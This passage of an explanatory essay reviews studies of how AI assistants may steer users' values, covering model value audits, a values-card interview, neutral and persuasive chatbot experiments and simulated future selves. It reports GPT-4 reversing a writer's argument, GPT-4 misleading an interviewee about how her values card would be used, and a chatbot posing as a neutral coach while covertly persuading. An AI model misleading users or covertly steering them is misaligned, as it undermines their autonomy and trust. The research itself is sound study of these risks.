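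GPT-4 was partly following instructions. Shahid and colleagues had asked for respectful and balanced comments, and it is hard to make a hostile remark about Muslims respectful without losing some of its meaning. But they had also told GPT-4 which side the writer was on, so reversing the argument was clearly a failure. In a coaching session, Ruth might say that couples shouldn't live apart because that isn't what marriage is. If the assistant restates this as a wish for "closeness and mutual support", it replaces a belief about tradition with one about care.

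She might well accept the new version. Shahid and colleagues showed 180 other people pairs of comments without saying how they had been written. About 60% of the time, readers chose GPT-4's version as closer to their own values. Americans who opposed same-sex marriage chose the human original 57% of the time. People who share a model's leaning are probably the least likely to notice it.

### Whose priorities these are

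Care for others gained ground in Shahid and colleagues' study but lost ground in Chen and colleagues', where the task was different. In the first study, GPT-4 rewrote public arguments about minorities, so care mostly meant kindness to strangers. In the second, which used Reddit dilemmas, connection often meant commitment to a particular friend or partner, with some sacrifice by the person asking. Security lost ground in the rewritten comments, while in the Reddit dilemmas it ranked below growth but above connection. Together, the two results suggest an outlook that favours tolerance of strangers and self-development but places rather little weight on duty and custom.

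*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a 2022 study of GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. On issues such as gun control, its answers were closer to dominant American values than to those of other nations. Shahid and colleagues list six later audits in which most models came closer to Western values than to Asian or African ones. Even models built in China and India often gave moderate answers that missed what was distinctive about those countries' cultures.

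The newest test, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026), partly supports this picture. Zhang, Chen and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the results on the same ten-value map as about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The models clustered tightly and resembled no country, Western or otherwise. Most models were further from their nearest country than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other (0.484 on the researchers' scale). About 92% of the gap came from where a model's average answer lay. Many models' answers also varied less than people's answers do within any one country.

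Most of the larger commercial models came closest to a type of person, about one in ten respondents, who cares a lot about stimulation, power and self-direction. All three values belong to the personal focus, so "individualist" seems a better description of these models than "Western". But the people answered a survey while the models worked through 625 designed scenarios, which may explain some of the distance between them. Newer versions have since replaced several of the models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

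### Whether the leanings are real

Language models may not have stable values to measure. Paul Röttger and colleagues raised this objection in 2024 after giving models the Political Compass, a popular political quiz. The models' answers changed when they no longer had to choose one of the quiz's options, and also when the statements were reworded. If a model's apparent values depend on how a question is asked, its questionnaire score may be a poor guide to how it will answer Ruth.

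Newer work gives the objection more support. Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* that models' value rankings aren't stable. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2026) compared the values in shorter and longer answers and found that training models to follow human preferences improves consistency only modestly. The situation also matters. *CoopValue* (2026) tested 24 models on 1,778 scenarios in which two of Schwartz's values conflicted, and examined how the models' preferences varied with the kind of cooperation involved.

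The inertia experiment is also less solid than it first appears. Lee and colleagues shuffled the order of the moral questions, found a correlation of 0.77 with the original results, and judged the leaning stable. But the centred score for avoiding harm fell from 0.60 to 0.14, and the score for authority rose from −0.54 to −0.08. The models still put avoiding harm above authority, but by about a fifth of the original margin.

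Some of these swings may be superficial. Huang (2026) argues in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* that a model can switch between yes and no without any change in its moral judgment. In the Reddit study, about 92.5% of choices stayed the same when Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the two options. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that answers vary around a fairly fixed centre, so the average is predictable even though a single answer is not.

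Studies of advice in real use don't rely on questionnaires. Huang and colleagues recorded what Claude wrote to people who described actual problems in their own words. They found both patterns, with a few values that turned up almost everywhere and thousands that depended on the task. But every user was different, so if Claude mentions boundaries to people with relationship troubles, that may be because many of them need boundaries. Questionnaires avoid this problem by holding the question fixed, but unlike real conversations, they don't resemble coaching.

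Models probably do have leanings on average, but the average doesn't reliably predict any single reply. Ruth could get a reply that emphasizes growth tonight and one that emphasizes loyalty tomorrow, after changing a few words in her question. Such random variation would cancel out over thousands of users, but it could still change what one person decides.

### A leaning inside a balanced reply

Suppose Ruth describes her dilemma to an assistant that has been instructed to stay neutral, and it replies: "Both choices have real merit. The new role could stretch you, raise your income and open doors you can't yet see. Staying would keep you close to your partner. What would you regret not having tried?"

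The reply leans toward the job, although it recommends nothing and every sentence in it is reasonable. The job comes first and gets sixteen words, while the partner gets eight. The reply lists three attractions of the job, one of them unlimited, since nobody can say what is behind a door she can't yet see. The closing question is about regret for things not tried, which favors the move because it is the only new option. "What would you regret having left?" would have sounded just as neutral but favored staying.

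The omissions are harder to spot. The reply includes no questions about what Ruth has promised her partner, what he would have to give up, or whether either of them has parents who will soon need help. These questions concern dependability, duty and custom. Ruth can argue with a sentence she dislikes, but she would have to think of the missing questions herself, and she came to the assistant partly because she was stuck.

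One such reply proves very little, because Ruth may have mentioned the job first and the assistant may have followed her order. To find out, a researcher could send the same dilemma hundreds of times, sometimes putting the partner's wish first and sometimes swapping the roles, so that the partner gets the offer and Ruth wants to stay. If the replies still tended to put the job first and give it twice as many words, the users' wording couldn't be the reason.

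That would show that the replies lean one way, but not how they affect Ruth. She might skim the reply, or have thought of everything in it already. She might notice that it favours the job and start defending her partner, so that it pushed her the other way. Or she might be so evenly torn that one question about regret was enough to sway her. No one with a dilemma read the verdicts that Chen and colleagues' models gave, and Huang and colleagues had only transcripts, so neither study shows which of these reactions is common. Finding out requires an experiment that measures people's values before and after they talk to a model, as Rahman and colleagues' did.

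## Reflective interviews and whether neutral questions change the answer

When an assistant interviews Ruth, she gives all the answers, but it chooses what to ask next, how to restate her replies and what to call the value they seem to reveal. It may therefore steer her, even though interviewing looks like the safest way to help. Counsellors make similar choices in methods such as motivational interviewing. Researchers have measured people's priorities before and after conversations with models instructed to stay neutral. The priorities changed, though it is less clear why.

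### The steps of a values interview

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes one such interview in unusual detail. The researchers wanted to collect values for training AI models, but a coach could use much the same procedure. GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans who matched the country in age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT, such as what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do, and said what ChatGPT should take into account. GPT-4 then asked about the participant's own life until it could state a value behind the opinion.

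Values here are more specific than Schwartz's broad aims. Klingefjord and colleagues, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, define them as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a real talk, but only the wish for intimacy reflects a value. The interviewer therefore asks what people pay attention to when they choose, and turns the answers into a "values card" with a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of things to attend to. Two people who both value honesty can get different cards because one watches for weak evidence and the other for words that a listener might misunderstand.

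The opening question sets the topic of the conversation. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote theirs in advance, but a general assistant makes up its own. It could ask Ruth what excites her about the job offer, which makes the job the topic and her partner a complication, or what a good week at home looks like, which makes the offer the complication.

The model has the most freedom when it chooses a follow-up question. GPT-4 had four suggested strategies: asking what the participant attended to in similar choices, what good thing a rule protects, when the participant had lived by the value, or whom they admired for living by it. Suppose Ruth says that she doesn't want to let her partner down but has waited years for a chance like this. A question about the waiting leads to a story about ambition, while a question about letting him down leads to one about loyalty, though she could answer either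 truthfully.

A model can easily add something when it restates a person's answer, as a published transcript shows. The participant, a Christian woman, began by calling abortion murder. She then recalled that in college she had once thought she was pregnant, and would have had an abortion. When GPT-4 asked what stood out to her now, she said that she had matured in her faith and changed her mind. GPT-4 replied that she seemed to value the process of maturing and reflecting. She had said only that her views had changed, and presumably she thought the new ones were right, but she didn't object. Later GPT-4 asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values. She said yes to both, in nearly the same words as the question, although she hadn't mentioned confidence before.

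GPT-4 first checks that the participant cares about the criteria for their own sake, and a separate prompt then produces a card naming the value. Her card was titled "Religious Adherence" and listed, among other things, feelings of loyalty and blessing, though neither word had appeared earlier in the conversation. The card omitted her stated reasons for opposing abortion, that life is sacred and the baby has a soul.

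Some of this was deliberate, because Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to get past slogans to the personal values behind them. They consider her card less ideological than her first statement, but that judgment depends on a definition of a value they chose before she typed anything. She might well have said that the belief about the baby's soul was the whole point.

The last step is a request for approval. The woman accepted her card on condition that it applied only to Christians, since encouraging people in other religions would go against her own. GPT-4 replied that the card was about her and wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone. This was misleading, because the project was collecting values to guide how a model treats people in general. When asked whether she was satisfied with the card as it stood, she said no. GPT-4 then narrowed the question to her own conversations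 with ChatGPT, and she said yes, "but only with fellow Christians." GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript shows no change to the card.

### What a user's approval proves

That was one conversation with a model that is now old, and most participants seem to have been happy with theirs. About 97% reached a card, which they could edit until they were satisfied, and 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. Participants also said they came away with a better idea of what mattered to them. They were probably not just being polite, because ratings were lower when Klingefjord and colleagues asked the same questions about two other exercises, in which participants voted on one another's short statements about how a chatbot should behave.

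The way the system handled duplicates makes people's approval of their cards harder to interpret. Before showing people a newly written card, it searched the existing cards for one with the same meaning, and if it found one, showed them that one instead. The 500 interviews produced only 85 distinct values, so most participants must have shared a card, often one that GPT-4 had first written for somebody else. When Klingefjord and colleagues asked about these merged cards afterwards, 95% of people felt well represented. A good matching system should get that result, since many people share values. But if people readily approve a card based on a stranger's interview, their approval doesn't show that the wording came from them.

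Participants later saw cards from other people's interviews, and 89% agreed that their own had ended up in a fair place among them. But Klingefjord and colleagues don't report interviewing anyone a second time with different questions, which might have produced a different card that the same person would also have approved. Ruth might approve a card about having the courage to grow, and after other questions she might equally approve one about standing by the people she loves. Both could be true of her, and her approval of either card wouldn't show which matters more to her.

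The choice blindness experiments found that people also defend answers they never gave, so a user who accepts a card and explains it fluently may still be explaining the model's idea. Yun and colleagues add that a system can reflect someone's values perfectly and still act against that person's interests. In their study, 65% of participants accepted that AI can understand human values, and people who believe this may check its summaries less carefully.

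### An experiment with neutral assistants

Rahman and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether a conversation changed people's priorities, which can't be judged from their approval of it. They assigned 200 US adults to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a fixed text, with 50 in each group. They registered their plan in advance and told participants that the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, without mentioning values.

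Each participant completed three rounds. In each round, they read a dilemma from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice and rated a new set of 19 portraits from the PVQ-RR. One dilemma was about a job offer, and Ruth's dilemma is modelled on it. Another came from an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship whose stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old had signed a lease two hours from home, although he paid half his family's rent and did most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability. All three dilemmas set values with a personal focus against values with a social focus, and the order varied between participants.

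Participants encountered AI only in the second round. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. All three had the same prompt, which named no values and told them not to argue for any value, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. Every chat began with the same prewritten message, which asked for the main things worth weighing. This kept the models from picking up on a participant's first inclination and agreeing with it. Participants then typed whatever they liked and could move on after five messages or ten minutes. The control group read a text of about 350 words under the same "thinking partner" label, which only restated considerations already in the dilemma.

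The outcome was the score from Ruth's example, personal focus minus social focus. The effect *E* is again the chat group's change minus the control group's, now worked out for each later round:

$$E_p = (C_p - C_1) - (T_p - T_1)$$

Here *C* is a chat group's average score, *T* is the average for the fixed text and *p* is the round, either 2 or 3. Some invented scores show how it works:

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
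|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Fixed text | −0.35 | −0.25 | −0.15 |

By round 2 the chat group has risen by 0.50 and the control group by 0.10, so *E* is 0.40. By round 3 the chat group is 0.30 above its starting point and the control group is 0.20 above its own, so *E* is 0.10. Most of the effect has disappeared because the chat group fell back and the control group kept rising.

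The real results followed a similar pattern:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change relative to control, round 2 | +0.43 | +0.38 | +0.31 |
| The same in standard deviations (*d*) | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

All three chat groups started on the social side of the midpoint and crossed to the personal side. The shift of 0.43 is as large as the one Ruth got by marking three portraits one step higher, but it is an average over 50 people. It is also about as large as many effects in experiments that openly promoted particular values.

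By round 3, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08, which could easily be chance. From round 2 to round 3, the chat groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27 while the control group rose by 0.11, so the control group's rise accounted for about a third of the narrowing. The chat groups ended the session somewhat more focused on personal values than they began, but so did people who had only read a text. Perhaps giving advice on dilemmas like these has a small effect of its own.

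### Which values moved

Most of the shift came from self-enhancement (achievement and the two kinds of power), which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to control. Centred scores for self-transcendence, which covers concern for others, fell. People's raw ratings of those portraits fell by only 0.01 to 0.20 points, but their average rating of all 19 portraits rose, which pulled the centred scores down, as in Ruth's example.

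The main result doesn't depend on this, because the outcome subtracts the same average from both the personal and the social half, so the average cancels out. People came to rate success and power as more like them, while their concern for others stayed about the same. Ruth could still care about her partner as much as before, but take the job because achievement had become just as important to her.

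Only three of the 19 portraits measure self-enhancement, so much of the result depends on how people rated a few sentences. The three sets of portraits also weren't equally easy to agree with. In a separate test with 100 people, average self-enhancement scores differed between sets by up to 0.37 points, about as much as the effect itself. Rahman and colleagues used the same mix of sets in every group and round, so these differences should cancel out.

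People moved in a common direction but did not become more alike in which values they ranked highest. By the third round, though, those who had chatted differed less from one another than the control group did in how strongly they favoured some values over others.

Participants also rated their assistant on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness. Together these ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in people's shifts, no more than chance might produce, though a study of 150 people could have missed a modest link. The control group rated its fixed text nearly as favourably as the others rated their assistants. Ruth can therefore infer very little about whether her assistant has influenced her from how much she likes and trusts it.

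People did use some of the model's words in their advice. Rahman and colleagues compared each piece of advice with its writer's own chat and with another person's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. The share of the advice's content words that also appeared in the model's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the writer's own chat. People rarely copied whole phrases. If reusing a model's words changed people's values, those who reused more should have shifted more, but the researchers found no such link.

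### What might have caused the shift

The shift followed conversations with a model, but the models' messages may not have caused it. The chat groups spent longer on the task and had to put their thoughts into writing instead of just reading. A few more minutes of writing in a notebook might have produced the same shift. The models could also raise new considerations, which the control text did not do. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the exchange from the effect of the extra time and reflection.

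Analysing the chats could help settle this. Rahman and colleagues measured how closely the advice resembled the chats, but they don't report scoring which values the models emphasised. They also didn't score whether people advised the stranger to choose the personal or the social option. The case for steering would be strong if the models focused on careers and freedom, and the people who read more of this shifted further. If the models gave both sides equal attention, something else would have to explain the shift, perhaps talking a problem through.

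Rahman and colleagues suggest that the shift reflects the leanings that audits have found in language models. The shift is in the same direction as those leanings, but the link is an inference. Huang and colleagues found that the values Claude expresses depend heavily on the task and on the values the user expresses, so a leaning found in an audit might not have appeared in these chats.

Agreement between the three models doesn't prove it either. They shared a prompt, an opening message and a set of dilemmas, and all three chat groups spent extra time. Any of these could have moved people in the same direction. For instance, asking what is worth weighing may lead people to list what somebody stands to gain. Or someone who has just worked through a hard problem with a clever assistant might feel capable, and so rate a portrait of a successful person as more like herself.

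A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. One group would talk to a model instructed to lean towards duty and care, another to a model leaning towards achievement, and a third would write alone for the same length of time. If all three groups moved towards achievement, the models' leanings would not be the reason.

It is also unclear how well the result applies to Ruth. Participants were advising strangers, and people who advise others tend to think in more abstract terms about what is desirable. Ruth would have to act on the decision herself, by packing the boxes and telling her partner. Rahman and colleagues think people could chat longer and disclose more about a personal dilemma, which would make the effect larger. A smaller effect seems just as possible. Participants had read a few hundred words about the stranger's relationship, so a model could easily bring up something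 new. Ruth knows far more about her own relationship than any assistant does, and may already have considered most of it.

### Neutral and persuasive chatbots on the same topic

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared neutral and persuasive chatbots in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. They asked 336 Americans to rate, on an eight-point scale, whether the government should cut or raise defence spending, both before and after a chat with a 2024 OpenAI model. Two of the three chatbots were instructed to persuade people by appealing to the careful use of public money. The third was instructed to stay neutral and ask balanced questions.

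| Chatbot's instructions | Average change in support for spending |
|---|---|
| Argue for cuts | −0.44 |
| Stay neutral | −0.25 |
| Argue for more spending | +0.18 |

People who used the neutral chatbot moved more than half as far as those who heard arguments for cuts, and the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. The neutral group's own shift narrowly missed statistical significance after Wise and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

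Some participants' comments hint at how a neutral chatbot could affect their answers. One conservative lowered their rating from 7 to 5 after the chat, explaining that education and public health were important to consider. Many others brought up schools and healthcare, so the chatbot may often have asked what else the money could buy. That is a fair question, but it invites people to think of reasons to cut a budget. It would be just as fair to ask what would happen if a war broke out.

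There are good reasons not to rely on this result, however. No group reconsidered the question without a chatbot, so people might have lowered their ratings anyway. The figures also seem inconsistent. The paper reports that 24 people raised their rating after the neutral chat and 17 lowered it. For the average change to be −0.25, those 17 would have had to drop by an average of more than three points, but Wise and colleagues describe drops of one or two points. One of the two sets of numbers may contain an error.

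Some people in the experiment moved against the chatbot's arguments. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot arguing for cuts, 12 came away wanting more spending. Wise and colleagues call this a backfire effect, but 9 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot did the same, so the arguments may have added little. Either way, people moving in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If an assistant pushed Ruth towards the job and pushed someone more stubborn away from it, a study could find no average change.

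### A persuader that poses as a neutral coach

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports much longer-lasting changes. In this experiment, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who was bad at her job. After each rating, they chatted for five minutes with a chatbot built on Doubao, a Chinese model, and then rated the act again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts once more.

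For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the person's mind. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

The persuading chatbot's instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and prohibited it from revealing which side it was promoting. It had to restate the event, ask for the person's reasons, offer a comparison, add a few considerations favoring that side, and finish with a summary and an open question. These steps are nearly the same as those of a values interview, so a user who read the conversation afterwards might struggle to tell the two apart.

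| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer again. To check whether this drift explained the result, Teng and colleagues looked separately at high and low ratings among people who had unrelated chats. Neither changed significantly during the session, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings in that group fell too, while the ratings of people the chatbot had persuaded to be more lenient held steady, so the gap between the groups narrowed. Teng and colleagues report that the effect grew stronger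 over the two weeks, but for leniency this is true only when people are compared with their own first ratings.

Participants' ratings of how severely each person deserved punishment changed much less consistently. The chats had a small overall effect on these ratings immediately afterward, but it had disappeared two weeks later. Teng and colleagues point out that their instructions to the chatbot mentioned only immorality.

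Participants found the persuading chatbot as likeable and convincing as the one that talked about pets, and Teng and colleagues conclude that people didn't notice the persuasion. That goes a little too far, since someone can notice an attempt to persuade them and still find it pleasant, and they don't report asking participants whether they had noticed.

### How these results fit together

At first sight the experiments disagree. Neutral conversations moved people in one of them and not in another, and the effects lasted for two weeks in one and less than half an hour in another. But they tested different things:

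| | Rahman and colleagues | Wise and colleagues | Teng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat about the issue | Priorities moved | Opinions may have moved | Not tested |
| Neutral chat about something else | Not tested | Not tested | No clear change |
| Persuasive chat about the issue | Not tested | Opinions differed by direction | Judgments moved both ways |
| Last measurement | One task later, with a new dilemma | Straight after the chat | Two weeks later, with the same acts |

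Talking about pets didn't change people's views of a corrupt manager, but a neutral discussion of the manager might have. Any conversation about an issue brings some considerations to mind and leaves others out, even if no one intends to persuade. The important comparison for Ruth is therefore between different conversations about the job offer, but none of these experiments varied the neutral questions.

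The difference in how long the effects lasted may come from the instructions. A persuader gives people reasons for one side, and people who have talked themselves into a view tend to keep it. Strandberg and colleagues found this a week after altering people's political answers. A neutral partner covers both sides, so people may leave the conversation with fewer reasons to keep a changed view.

The difference may also come from what the researchers measured. Teng and colleagues asked about the same acts again, so people only had to remember their conclusions. Rahman and colleagues gave people a different dilemma and different portraits in the third round, so the shift could last only if it carried over from, say, a stranger's job offer to a stranger's quarrel with his stepfather. The researchers didn't ask again about the dilemma people had discussed, so people's view of it could have stayed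 changed after their general priorities had returned to what they were before.

If so, measuring Ruth's values a week later could give false reassurance. She might rank achievement and loyalty as she always had, yet still believe she ought to take the job because she reached that conclusion on the night achievement briefly seemed more important. This is a guess, because no experiment has tracked both a person's priorities and her verdict on her own dilemma. To test it, researchers would have to ask about both several times over the following weeks.

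Ruth will also probably discuss a decision like this more than once. If she returns to it every evening, each conversation could renew the shift before she decides, or the effect could wear off as the questions become familiar. Rahman and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They also warn that a value profile taken right after a chat may partly reflect the chat, and suggest measuring values before the chat or after a delay. A coaching program that writes Ruth's values card at the end of a session records her priorities when they are most likely to differ from her usual ones.

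## Talking to a simulated future self

An assistant that interviews Ruth influences her through its questions, and one that plays her at seventy also has to make up the older Ruth's answers. Since 2024, researchers have tested several such simulations, mostly to see whether they help people feel closer to their older selves. One experiment also tested whether they change people's decisions.

### Why the connection matters

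Future self-continuity is how connected a person feels to her future self. Questionnaires usually measure how similar the two selves seem to her, how vividly she can picture the older one and how positively she feels about it. The connection is often weak. UCLA Anderson Review's *Young Adults, With an AI Bot, Chat With Their 60-Year-Old Selves* describes work from about 15 years ago in which decision-making researcher Hal Hershfield and his colleagues found that the brain processes a person's older self as a stranger. Someone who feels that way may see paying into a pension as giving the money to another person.

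People who feel more connected to their future selves tend to have better mental health, do better academically and be wealthier, according to *Looking Back From the Future*. These links don't prove much by themselves, because having a life that is going well could make people feel more connected to their future selves. Experiments are better evidence. When researchers strengthened the connection, people exercised for longer, procrastinated less and saved more. *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which bank customers who saw aged pictures of themselves were 16% more likely to pay into a retirement account.

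People's feeling of closeness to their future selves is fairly easy to manipulate. *The effect of future self-continuity on intertemporal decision making* describes one method. Participants read either that people's values, beliefs and personality hardly change over a lifetime or that they change a great deal, and then wrote about their present and future selves. So Ruth might feel close to her older self because she has just read that they will share values, whether or not that is true.

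Almost any older Ruth would be glad to have saved money. Whether she would be glad to have taken the job depends on what she cares about, which is close to the question Ruth started with. Whoever writes the simulated older Ruth can answer that question for her. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* compared interventions in 63 countries, including an exercise in which people imagined a letter from themselves in 2030 about the climate action they wished they had taken. The exercise used no AI, and participants imagined the letter themselves, but the researchers had chosen its message.

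### Which parts the model invents

Future You, a system that Pataranutaporn and colleagues built, simulates users aged 18 to 30 as they might be at 60. A user first answers questions about her life so far, including the people who matter most to her, a low point and a turning point. She also describes the career, finances and family life she would like at 60. Software then ages her photograph, after which GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, writes a "future memory", a life story told by the user at 60. She then chats with this older self.

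The researchers' template for the memory introduces the user as "a successful" member of the profession she hopes to enter, who can give "definitive advice and life lessons". It then inserts her answers, which GPT-3.5 expands into stories in response to further prompts. In the researchers' example, a user hopes to teach high-school biology in Boston, and the model adds a struggling student who finally passes and an exciting field trip to a nature preserve. Before the user types anything, the character must also tell the happiest stories about its family and say that the future might differ from what she expects.

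Later versions animate the portrait and speak in a copy of the user's voice. With those included, the contributions divide roughly like this:

| Part | What the user supplies | What the designers or the model supply |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Her past, the people close to her, her hopes | The choice of questions |
| Future memory | The hopes, in her own words | Whether they came true, and the scenes that show it |
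| Portrait | A photograph | The signs of age, the expression, the setting |
| Voice | A short recording | Every sentence it speaks |
| Conversation | Her questions | The opening stories and all the answers |

Suppose Ruth wants help because she may not be able to both run a department and grow old with her partner. She writes that she hopes for both. The template makes her future self a successful head of department, and the opening prompt includes a request for happy family stories, so her partner is probably still with her. A future in which every hope came true does little to help her rank her values, because it contains no conflict between them.

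Psychologists distinguish the self a person hopes to become from the one they expect and the one they fear, as *Future Self-Continuity and Psychological Well-Being in Chinese College Students* explains. Future You simulates mainly the hoped-for self, but a language model can also describe a less hopeful future. In *Letters from Future Self* (2025), which looked three years ahead, a model replied to one participant as a busy second-year reporter who sometimes doubted the choice of career. Another participant, who wrote the reply without a model, described work that was going okay but two years behind plan, less smoking and drinking, and good friends but no partner yet. Both replies are believable, but the doubts in the first came from the model, while the second shows what the participant expected and could live with.

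### How well models imitate real people

Nobody will be able to compare the simulated Ruth with the real one for decades, but researchers can test whether a model can imitate people as they are now. Many have done so, partly because companies would like to survey models instead of customers. They call the imitation a digital twin, a language model given a lot of information about one person that then answers new questions as that person would.

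Some early results were encouraging. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, summarise a study by J. S. Park and colleagues, who used an AI interviewer to question 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model. People don't answer a survey identically twice, so the researchers divided the model's accuracy by each person's own consistency over two weeks:

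$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{model's accuracy in predicting the person}}{\text{person's accuracy in repeating their own answers}}$$

The model scored 0.83 on a general survey of American attitudes. But a model given only people's demographic details scored 0.74, so the two hours of conversation added just 0.09.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They had over 500 answers from each participant, covering personality, thinking skills and economic choices. They invited these people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and had the twins answer the same questions. Accuracy for each outcome was

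$$1 - \frac{\text{average gap between person and twin}}{\text{length of the scale}}$$

This measure can be high even when the twins miss the differences between people. If three people answer 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale and their twins all answer 4, the average gap is two thirds of a point and the accuracy is 0.89. Peng and colleagues therefore also measured the correlation, which is high only if people who score higher than others have twins that do too.

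| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A correlation of about 0.2 means that the twins captured roughly 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers differed from those of the people they were imitating by an average of 0.252 of the scale, but from those of the same model with no personal information by 0.175. Peng and colleagues compare the model without personal information to a prior, and find that adding the information didn't change its answers enough. Most of the results come from GPT-4.1, which newer models outperform, but the other models they tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall on this task.

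Kinzinger and Hartmann had more success using answers from a long-running German household survey. Their best twins reached 78.8% accuracy on questions the model hadn't seen, and the best correlation was 0.59, which explained about 35% of the variation. Much of the difference may come from the questions, because Kinzinger and Hartmann tested the twins on other questions from the same survey, while Peng and colleagues used new studies, often with situations the model had no comparable answers for. Ruth's dilemma seems more like those situations.

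When the model had all the available information, the German digital twins were also more accurate if it received people's past answers directly rather than in a narrative summary. A future memory is also a narrative, and much of it is invented.

Free writing may be an even weaker basis than survey answers. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had four fairly old models fill in a personality questionnaire as particular Facebook users, based on their posts. Neither including the posts nor adding more of them consistently improved the predictions. The models did best for people near the middle of each trait and often gave middling answers for people at the extremes. If Ruth is unusually loyal or restless, her simulated older self might well be less so, because most people are.

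These studies measured present attitudes, traits and behaviour, and a good portrait of Ruth today could still be a poor guide to her at seventy. The researchers who build future selves accept this and describe them as aids to imagination. That is a fair defence, since a novel can help Ruth think about her life without being about her. But unlike a novel, a simulated future self is presented as Ruth, and its errors aren't random. Where Ruth has supplied no information, the model relies on its prior, and several models favour growth over connection when the two conflict.

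### What the trials found

The first Future You trial included 344 people, whom the researchers had assigned at random to four groups. One group filled in the life questionnaire and chatted with their older selves for 10 to 30 minutes. Another filled in the questionnaire only, a third talked to a general chatbot, and the last just answered the surveys before and after. The table shows average changes on seven-point scales:

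| | Future You (73) | Questionnaire only (76) | General chatbot (103) | Surveys only (92) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future self-continuity | +0.42 | +0.22 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Similarity to the older self | +0.58 | +0.13 | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| Vividness of the older self | +0.47 | +0.33 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| Anxiety | −0.68 | −0.04 | −0.12 | +0.21 |
| Feeling unmotivated | −0.77 | −0.14 | −0.58 | +0.15 |
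| Self-reflection | −0.04 | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Insight | +0.03 | −0.07 | +0.04 | −0.07 |

Future You raised future self-continuity the most, but writing about one's own future without a simulation raised it about half as much. The general chatbot reduced feelings of being unmotivated nearly as much as Future You did. Future You reduced anxiety more than the general chatbot did, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

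The groups showed no clear differences in positive emotion, optimism, self-esteem, feeling overwhelmed or consideration of future consequences. They did differ in sense of agency, but it rose most with the general chatbot. Self-reflection and insight, which matter most to somebody trying to find out what she values, hardly changed in any group. Those scales may be too general to detect the effect of one conversation, but the trial gives no reason to think that people understood themselves better afterwards.

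The simulation most clearly added a feeling of similarity to one's future self, and the way it was built may explain this. The model based the older self on the user's present hopes and had it say things like "when I was your age". Unsurprisingly, users remarked that its values and beliefs seemed consistent with their own. Pataranutaporn and colleagues think the system might help people who underestimate how much they will change. It could just as easily lead them to underestimate this even more, by showing a 25-year-old a 60-year-old self whose values are the same as theirs are now.

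*Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, compared ways of presenting the older self. It assigned 92 Americans to four groups of 23, who talked for about seven to ten minutes with a text chatbot, a copy of their own voice, a talking portrait with that voice, or an impersonal voice assistant. After adjusting for starting scores, future self-continuity was higher than with the impersonal assistant by 0.60 points for text, 0.74 for the portrait and 0.76 for the voice alone. The three formats didn't differ significantly from one another, although a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

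The direct comparison did not show the gains in emotional well-being and motivation over the control group that the abstract also reports. Some scores rose within particular groups, but the effects on mood, motivation and hope were no longer significant once Albrecht and colleagues compared the groups and corrected for the number of tests. The effect on similarity, which had been the clearest gain in the first trial, was not significant either.

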